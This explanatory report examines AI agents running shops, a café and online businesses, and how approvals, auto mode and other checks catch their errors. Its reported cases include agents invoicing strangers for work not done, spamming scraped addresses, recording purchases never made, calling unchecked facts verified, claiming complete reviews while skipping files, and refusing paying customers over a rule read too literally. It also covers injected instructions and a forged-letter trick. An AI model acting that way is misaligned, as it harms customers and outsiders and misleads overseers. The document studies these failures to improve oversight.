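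The founders told KTVU that they would switch to better models as new ones came out. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), citing Andon Labs, reports that Luna was running on Claude Fable 5 in July, though some August coverage still named Sonnet 4.6. If the switch happened by July, the losses occurred under two models, one of them far more capable than any in Project Vend.

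### The forgotten attendance policy

Luna was as generous to its employees as Claudius had been to customers. Luna and Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, approved all 26 requests for time off that they received, according to Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026). In one case, an employee asked Luna for the next day off to attend a friend's graduation, and nobody could cover the shift. The employee decided it would be better to work, but Luna insisted on the day off, and the shop closed for the day.

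A considerate human manager might have done the same, and the lost sales were probably small. Petersson told the New York Times that it was promising to see an AI put employees' well-being first. But an agent that approves every request isn't weighing the employee's interests against the shop's, and it may not protect the employee either. When an employee who was saving for a car asked to work every day in May, Luna agreed. Huxiu reports that local law forbids working seven days in a row, and people at Andon Labs had to reverse the decision. Luna also posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel and offered to send another employee money by Venmo, though it had no Venmo account. Claudius had made up a Venmo account a year earlier.

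Luna wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it when the handbook dropped out of the model's limited working memory. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training. Huxiu reports that it never gave a formal warning.

An Andon Labs employee eventually suggested that Luna find and read the handbook. Luna then noticed the pattern and recommended a formal warning, which was sensible given what it knew. The Andon Labs employee replied that several formal conversations had already taken place in person, and asked Luna to consider whether this was really the right job for the man. Petersson has admitted that this was a "leading question", according to Profile. Luna recommended parting ways only after this exchange. People at the company reviewed the recommendation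 and carried it out.

The firing is poor evidence of what Luna would have done alone, although news coverage presented it as the first time an AI had fired a person. Luna's months of inaction are more informative. Petersson said a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that Andon Labs considers poor memory one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes. Such failures are fairly easy to prevent, since the harness could compare opening times with the policy every day and show Luna the result, much as Project Vend's inventory system showed Claudius its costs.

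Memory doesn't explain every mistake. In July, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, then running on Fable 5, recorded this as "no issue".

### A café run by other companies' models

Mona showed some of the same weaknesses while running on models from outside Anthropic. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that the café ran first on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mona approved time off as readily as Luna did, and offered one applicant more pay than the applicant had asked for. If training for helpfulness causes these weaknesses, they should appear in other companies' models too, because all the large developers train their models to be helpful. An AI supervisor from another company might therefore share some of the shopkeeper's blind spots.

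The café's purchasing was worse than the shop's. According to Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week, although the café had no stove. When staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

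Some of the café's difficulties came from rules designed for people. Many Swedish companies ask customers to identify themselves with BankID, a digital identity that an AI can't hold. Vedomosti reports that this led to extra costs and that Mona signed a three-year fixed-price electricity contract instead of finding the cheapest supplier.

The café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000 while Mona ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. After the change to GPT-5.5, Mona monitored the finances more closely and cut the excessive orders. Replacing the model in a running business gives a cleaner comparison than Project Vend does, but it still favors the second model, because any new café spends heavily on equipment and stock in its first months.

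### How much of the work people do

All these businesses depend on people for more than stacking shelves. Andon Labs' founders helped Luna with the lease, permits and other legal matters. The company formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. Its researchers read the messages Luna sends to the workers, and separate software compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule.

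The shop's employees also do some of the managing. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," one of them, Kaia Rivera, told the New York Times, because Luna forgets things. A barista in Stockholm said that Mona would have struggled without someone there to put things right. In Project Vend, people approved the purchases, stopped the onion contract and removed the impostor.

This help makes it hard to judge the agent from the shop's accounts, because some of it prevented losses and the time people spent on it may not be recorded at all. Supervising a shop for an hour a day at $50 an hour would cost about $1,500 a month. A single vending machine might not earn that much, though a large chain could perhaps spread the work over hundreds of shops. Anthropic argued after the first phase that AI managers don't have to be perfect if they can compete with people at a lower cost, but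 that cost has to include paying the people who correct them.

### Whether a person would do better

Andon Labs is much more positive about vending machines than about its shop and café. In June 2026 Petersson said that after six months the machine at Anthropic was doing so well that it had become a bit boring. After a year, he added, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

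Some evidence supports Petersson's claim. The loss-making weeks had largely ended by December 2025, and models have improved a lot since. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that leading models were running the machine at a profit by late 2025. But Petersson gave no figures for 2026, and no person has run the same machine for comparison. His company also stands to gain from the claim, since in September it launched Pion, a platform where agents run businesses for outside operators.

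A trial at Fortune magazine before the same interview supports part of what he said. About 25 editors and reporters asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference, and tried to trick it. One used Claude to forge a letter on hotel stationery that named senior Fortune staff and presented a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it, whereas Claudius had accepted an unsupported claim about a vote. However, Vendo lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once. It recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time.

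Petersson says agents do best when the operation is simple. A vending machine sells a few products to people in one office, and a mistake usually costs a few dollars. A shop has to manage employees and contractors, follow city rules, and pay rent even on days without customers.

### The agent or the business

Andon Market might have lost money under any manager. Its rent is about $250 a day. The Ukrainian site bzh.life, summarising Bloomberg, reports that Luna calculated the shop would need to earn about $500 a day to break even. If that figure means sales, and the goods cost half their retail price, $250 would be left, which would cover the rent but no wages. Paying one person $160 a day as well would require daily sales of $820.

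The losses so far are about the size of the rent. Bloomberg put them at roughly $13,000 in late April. If the account stood at $87,000 then, it fell by around $7,000 a month until mid-August. It is unclear how much of the rent and wages Luna pays from that account, but *Andon Labs lance Pion* also attributes the early losses of the shop and the café to these two costs. The founders chose the lease, and they told Business Insider they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the startup.

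Making the agent responsible for what the shop sold may have been a weakness, though. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst at GlobalData, said that AI tends towards the average while speciality shops depend on being different, according to World Journal's *AI老闆操辦一切*. In the same article, the marketing professor David Schweidel questioned whether customers would return once the novelty wore off. The novelty also gives Luna an advantage, because few new gift shops get national press coverage, and a human manager would have had to attract customers without that coverage.

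More recent tests involved no lease and let agents choose their own business. In September, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) described a test in which seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. None had any revenue after 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 had invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 had sent unwanted emails to job seekers whose addresses it had collected from a web forum. Nobody asked these agents for favours, so they did not have Luna's problem of being too kind, but their instruction covered only making money and did not rule out harming people outside the business.

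Andon Labs' own version, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, added rules that banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. Three of the newest models each started five online businesses on November 30, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Revenue | Average loss per business |
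|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing. It took a rule about delivering within 24 hours so literally that it turned away paying customers. Someone who wanted a working business would probably prefer Fable 5.2, whose businesses sold things such as funeral programmes and energy reports for building permits.

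Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly covering the roughly $1,710 its five businesses spent, but not the cost of running the model or fulfilling the extra orders. This suggests that the agent's weak selling caused a large part of the shortfall. But the typical rate presumably includes established businesses, and few new companies run by people make a profit in their first 77 hours.

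## How the failures combine in deployment

Luna forgot its own attendance policy, approved every request for time off, and had no goal more specific than making a profit. Fixing any one of these problems would have left the shop with the other two. The nine cases in this table range from tests that mostly isolate one source of failure to businesses where several occur together.

| Case | Main source of failure | Could the user see the loss? | Could anyone undo it? | What reduced it |
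|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated customer-service and web tasks | Wrong actions that varied between runs | Only by checking the result | Yes in the tests, with more trouble in a real shop | Newer models, mainly by succeeding more often |
| Long software tasks | A first mistake the agent didn't notice | Rarely from the last step, which usually looked correct | Usually, except for deleted data | Tests that exposed the error, and a checker that chose among finished attempts |
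| Remote Labor Index | Missing skill | Yes, on opening the files | Yes, by rejecting the work | Stronger models with more time and better software |
| Personal assistants | Permissions that covered more than the user realised | Usually, but only afterwards | Some purchases, but not a disclosed address | Approval before each purchase |
| Project Deal | A weaker bargainer | No | No, once people had exchanged the goods | A stronger model |
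| Magentic Marketplace and similar tests | Settling for an early offer | Only by comparing other offers | No, the agent had already paid | Newer models, and a harness that kept the search going |
| Hidden instructions | Commands planted in what the agent read | Perhaps only after money or data had gone | Rarely | Training and automatic checks |
| Vending-Bench | Dishonest suppliers, and a goal that left out honesty | The balance was visible, but not the lies behind it | No, payments were final | Changes in training, with side effects |
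| Shops run by Claude | Giving in to requests, and forgetting rules | Yes, in the accounts | Partly, when people stepped in | Looking up costs before quoting a price, and human help |

The evidence for the last column is much stronger for Project Deal, which compared models on the same items, than for Project Vend, where several things changed at once.

Users had most trouble noticing a loss when the agent had simply made a poor deal. Requiring the user's approval does little to prevent such losses, because the purchase looks reasonable on the screen and the user agrees to it.

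### Vague requests and persuasive sellers

If a user asks for "a good pair of shears" for under $60, the request leaves "good" undefined. An agent may take its definition from the page it is reading, where the seller can present the features of its most profitable pair as the ones serious gardeners look for. The purchase would pass both a budget check and a fraud check, because the price is under $60 and the seller hasn't lied.

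The CAVEAT shops steered agents towards worse products even when the request identified exactly one best product. A vaguer request would presumably give the shops more influence, but CAVEAT didn't vary how vague the requests were, so the size of the effect is unknown.

People can exploit loose rules about authority in a similar way. In Project Vend, an employee turned a vote on what to name the chief executive into one that elected a colleague as chief executive.

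### A mistake that later steps trust

An early error can do more damage than its size suggests, because the agent keeps building on it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering research questions, to find the earliest fault that contributed to each final failure. In the 88 question-answering runs, this fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and passed it to another, and the team then acted on it.

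The agents often had the information they needed to catch the error. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

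The sample included only failed runs, so it left out every run where an agent noticed the contradiction and recovered. The study is therefore good evidence of how failures develop, but it can't show how often agents ignore evidence in general.

In 29 of these runs, an agent, a tool or a checker flagged a problem, but no response removed the whole error. The usual response was to retry or make a new plan, and the new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief. Four responses removed part of the error.

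A seller's lie can become a false belief of this kind. Suppose a seller falsely promises Thursday delivery and the agent writes "arrives Thursday" in its notes. The note doesn't show that the date came from the seller, so a later step that checks the purchase against the notes will find no problem. Wang and colleagues recommend that stored facts keep their source and uncertainty, since a summary can turn "not checked" into "verified". A note that read "seller promises Thursday, no delivery record found" would give the user a reason to choose another shop.

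### When one safeguard weakens another

Newer data show that approval fatigue can badly weaken an approval gate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. To find out how much attention users paid when approving, the company had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run.

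The testers refused dangerous commands only 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than programmers whose own work was at risk. That doesn't explain the decline over a session as easily, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

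Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. A strict rule can therefore protect users less than a lenient one they leave on.

People examine some requests more closely than others. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. Many of them were probably changing the agent's direction rather than spotting a danger, which makes a plan a good place to catch a misunderstanding. Someone who sees "find highly rated pruning shears under $60" in a plan can reply that their sister already has some.

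Safeguards can conflict in other ways. The training change that apparently made Claude Opus 4.8 more honest also seems to have made it easier to cheat. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which the same intervention rescued some runs but disrupted others that were going well. The researchers therefore got better results by choosing when to intervene.

### Expected losses over a year of purchases

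A simple example shows how these failures add up for one user. Suppose an agent makes 200 purchases a year. Each has a 2% chance of a slip that costs $30, a 5% chance of a misreading that costs $15, and a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fraud that costs $1,000. The expected loss from each source is the number of purchases times the chance times the cost:

- slips: 200 × 0.02 × $30 = $120
- misreadings: 200 × 0.05 × $15 = $150
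- fraud: 200 × 0.0005 × $1,000 = $100

The total is $370 a year. Each year the user would notice about four slips and ten misreadings, but in nine years out of ten there would be no fraud. Someone judging the agent by experience would therefore tend to worry about errors like a wrong address and forget the risk to their bank account.

Now suppose the user approves every purchase, and each approval takes 50 cents' worth of their time, or $100 a year in total. If the approvals catch 80% of slips and misreadings, they save $216, for a net gain of $116. They don't catch any fraud in this example, because the user sees the same convincing page as the agent.

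| Expected yearly cost | No approvals | Approve every purchase | Approvals, and at most $200 at risk | Approvals, and up to $10,000 at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | $120 | $24 | $24 | $24 |
| Misreadings | $150 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Fraud | $100 | $100 | $20 | $1,000 |
| User's time | $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Total | $370 | $254 | $174 | $1,154 |

A prepaid card that never holds more than $200 would produce the third set of costs. The card saves another $80 and takes almost none of the user's time. Giving the agent access to a $10,000 account instead makes fraud by far the largest cost, even though the agent is no easier to fool. The true increase could be larger, because a larger balance gives attackers a reason to try harder.

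Approvals are worth the $100 of time they take only if the user is attentive enough to catch at least 37% of slips and misreadings. A user who caught only 13.6%, as the paid testers did, would save about $37 and be $63 worse off than with no approvals. Users may catch more than the testers did, because a wrong total on a checkout screen is probably easier to spot than a dangerous command.

Asking the user to approve only the riskier purchases can be better than asking them to approve every one. Suppose a quarter of the purchases, such as those from unfamiliar shops, account for 70% of the losses from slips and misreadings. Approving only those would take $25 of the user's time and save $151. The net gain of $126 is slightly more than the gain from approving everything, even before counting any improvement in the user's attention from having fewer purchases to check.

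The three risks are not independent, although the example treats them that way. An agent that misreads the request and goes to an obscure shop is also more likely to encounter fraud. The user could reduce both risks by naming a few trusted shops in the request.

### How organisations limit their agents

Organisations have mostly limited the agents they deploy to short, fixed sequences of steps. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents, analysed 86 systems that were in use or on trial, and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems. Of the systems whose builders answered the question, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five.

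Developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance in 16 of the 20 cases studied through interviews. In one, the agent always checks a patient's insurance cover, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, then the risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that team confined it to an isolated environment and tested the agent's changes before release.

The teams also limited the damage a mistake could do. One agent that investigates software outages can read the company's systems but not change them, so it writes a report and an engineer decides what to do. About half of the surveyed systems served the organisation's own employees. Interviewed teams said they often started with employees because errors were less serious and experts were close by.

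Thirty-eight percent of the builders chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Seventy-four percent had people check the agent's work, and 52% used another model, often alongside people. Only 31 builders answered the question about checking, so those percentages are rough. A better model doesn't always help. One team kept older models running because newer ones broke workflows it had built around how the old models behaved.

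These results come from volunteers, many of them in the researchers' own networks, and the data are a year old. They show what builders considered prudent in 2025, but not whether a ten-step limit made the systems succeed, because the survey had no comparison group of similar agents without one.

Programmers have given their agents more freedom. Anthropic found in early 2026 that new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong.

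That approach requires someone to be watching. In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step is less practical on a long task, so people are less involved in the tasks that have more opportunities for a hidden mistake.

Since August, new Claude Code sessions on most plans have started in auto mode, the action-blocking safeguard from Anthropic's injection tests. Software now does much of the approval work that users did before. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

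Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. The three companies she describes were all chosen by Anthropic, which sells the product. Even these enthusiastic customers still have people check some of the agent's work. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every action that touches live systems. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. If Matt Robb's assistant had come with that rule, it would have had to ask before sending a stranger his address.

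### Matching controls to errors

Different controls catch different errors. For each failed run, Wang and colleagues recorded which controls would have detected the error and been able to act on it, and which was the most direct. The examples in this table apply their categories to the birthday errand.

| Control | Example on the birthday errand | Share of failed runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
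|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | A second model reads the shop's page and compares it with the order | 74% | 11 |
| Task contract fixed at the start | The budget, deadline and recipient stay unchanged as the plan develops | 67% | 17 |
| Fresh check of the facts | The agent looks up the price and stock again before paying | 43% | 17 |
| Stopping rule | The agent gives up after three failed checkouts | 40% | 14 |
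| Source kept with each fact | The delivery date carries the label "seller's claim" | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | The user reads the order before payment | 33% | 0 |
| Enforced rule | The payment system refuses anything over $60 | 32% | 3 |
| Test with a known answer | A program adds up the total | 21% | 8 |

Keeping the source was most often the most direct remedy, because agents had invented many of the facts that misled them. Human review could have reached a third of the runs, but it was never the most direct remedy.

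Restarting from an earlier point would have fixed 35 runs if the error had been detected. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, so a restart would have repeated it.

These figures are tentative because a Claude model read and labelled the runs, and nobody reran them with the controls in place to see whether they worked. As a partial check, the model's labels were compared with people's where possible, and in 59% of those runs the model placed the fault within one step of where people had marked it. The tasks were also mostly questions and programming, with no customers or sellers, and almost no action affected a system outside the test. The low score for enforced rules is therefore little evidence of how useful they would be in shopping, where a spending limit protects the user from losses that these agents could not cause.

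Controls against deception need evidence that the deceiver doesn't supply. Wang and colleagues cite a study of models that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the models used a source that several of them shared. Counting independent sources instead of votes kept the same level of safety but blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% under the best voting rule. In the shears example, five models that read the same seller's page would count as one source, and a carrier's delivery record as a second.

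A check can also go out of date before the agent acts. If the user approves $52 and the shop then adds $11 for shipping, the approval no longer matches the payment. The payment system can prevent this mismatch by allowing only a payment of the approved amount to the approved seller.

Adding a second check helps less when it misses the same errors as the first. The chance that an error gets past both is

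P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

In the Claude Code experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the testers refused 143, but only six of those 143 were commands that auto mode had let through. The testers caught about 5% of what auto mode missed, well below their overall rate of 13.6%. Together the two would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A person who knows something the software doesn't, such as what the sister owns, would add much more.

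The results for auto mode come from the company that makes it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, agrees that constantly asking users for confirmation doesn't make them safe. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants independent tests. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running its tests. The download command looks routine, but the program it runs could steal the user's data. He therefore prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

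### The cost of checking

As agents take on longer tasks, the time people spend checking the results could become the main cost. Wang and colleagues argue that the cost of a success has to include the failed attempts and the effort of reviewing them. If each attempt costs C in computing and R in review, and succeeds with probability s, then on average each success costs

(C + R) / s

Suppose a job takes a person ten hours at $60 an hour, or $600. An agent's attempt costs $40 in computing, takes two hours to review at the same rate, and succeeds half the time. Each success takes two attempts on average, so it costs $320, of which $240 is review. Making the computing free would lower the cost to $240, while halving the review time would lower it to $200.

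Doubling the length of the job doubles the cost of computing and review and, if the risk of failure is constant, lowers the success rate to 25%. Each success then costs $1,280, more than the $1,200 a person would charge. But when tasks doubled in length for agents at OpenAI, their success rate fell only from 46% to 35%. With a similar proportional drop in this example, each success would cost about $840, and the agent would still be worth using.

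Some evidence suggests that review costs more than running the agent. In interviews by Pan and colleagues, teams said their agents' running costs were negligible compared with the pay of the doctors or engineers who would otherwise do the work. Running costs aren't negligible for every job, though. A simulated year of operating one vending machine with GPT-6 Astra cost $810 in fees.

Agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At ten minutes a review, the difference is 16 hours over 1,000 tasks. The system that needed less review probably gave better signals of which results to check.

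Spending more time on review doesn't guarantee that people find errors. In one study, 36 people supervised a programming agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal a particular fault.

The main reply is that better models need fewer attempts and that software can do much of the checking, as it already does in programming when good tests exist. One agent at Nuro ran experiments from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., measuring its own progress, and had three proposed changes ready for engineers in the morning. People still had to review the changes, but nobody had to supervise the experiments.

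How fast the savings arrive depends on how quickly agents improve at real work, where progress has been slower than tests suggest. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time on the company's own work grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

Users also can't rely on agents alone to carry out checks and report them accurately. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, programming agents skipped files they had been told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. In another experiment, agents noticed 91% of faults that came with an error message but only 59% of those that returned a plausible wrong value. A separate program that records which files the agent opened would easily expose skipped files. Detecting plausible wrong values requires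 another source to compare them with.

Some parts of a shopping agent's work take longer to check than others. Software can instantly compare the total with the budget, and the user can tell in a few seconds whether their sister would like the present. Finding out whether another shop had a better offer takes about as long as doing the shopping again. A second agent could repeat the search, using computing instead of the user's time, but it would have to start from the original request rather than the first agent's shortlist.
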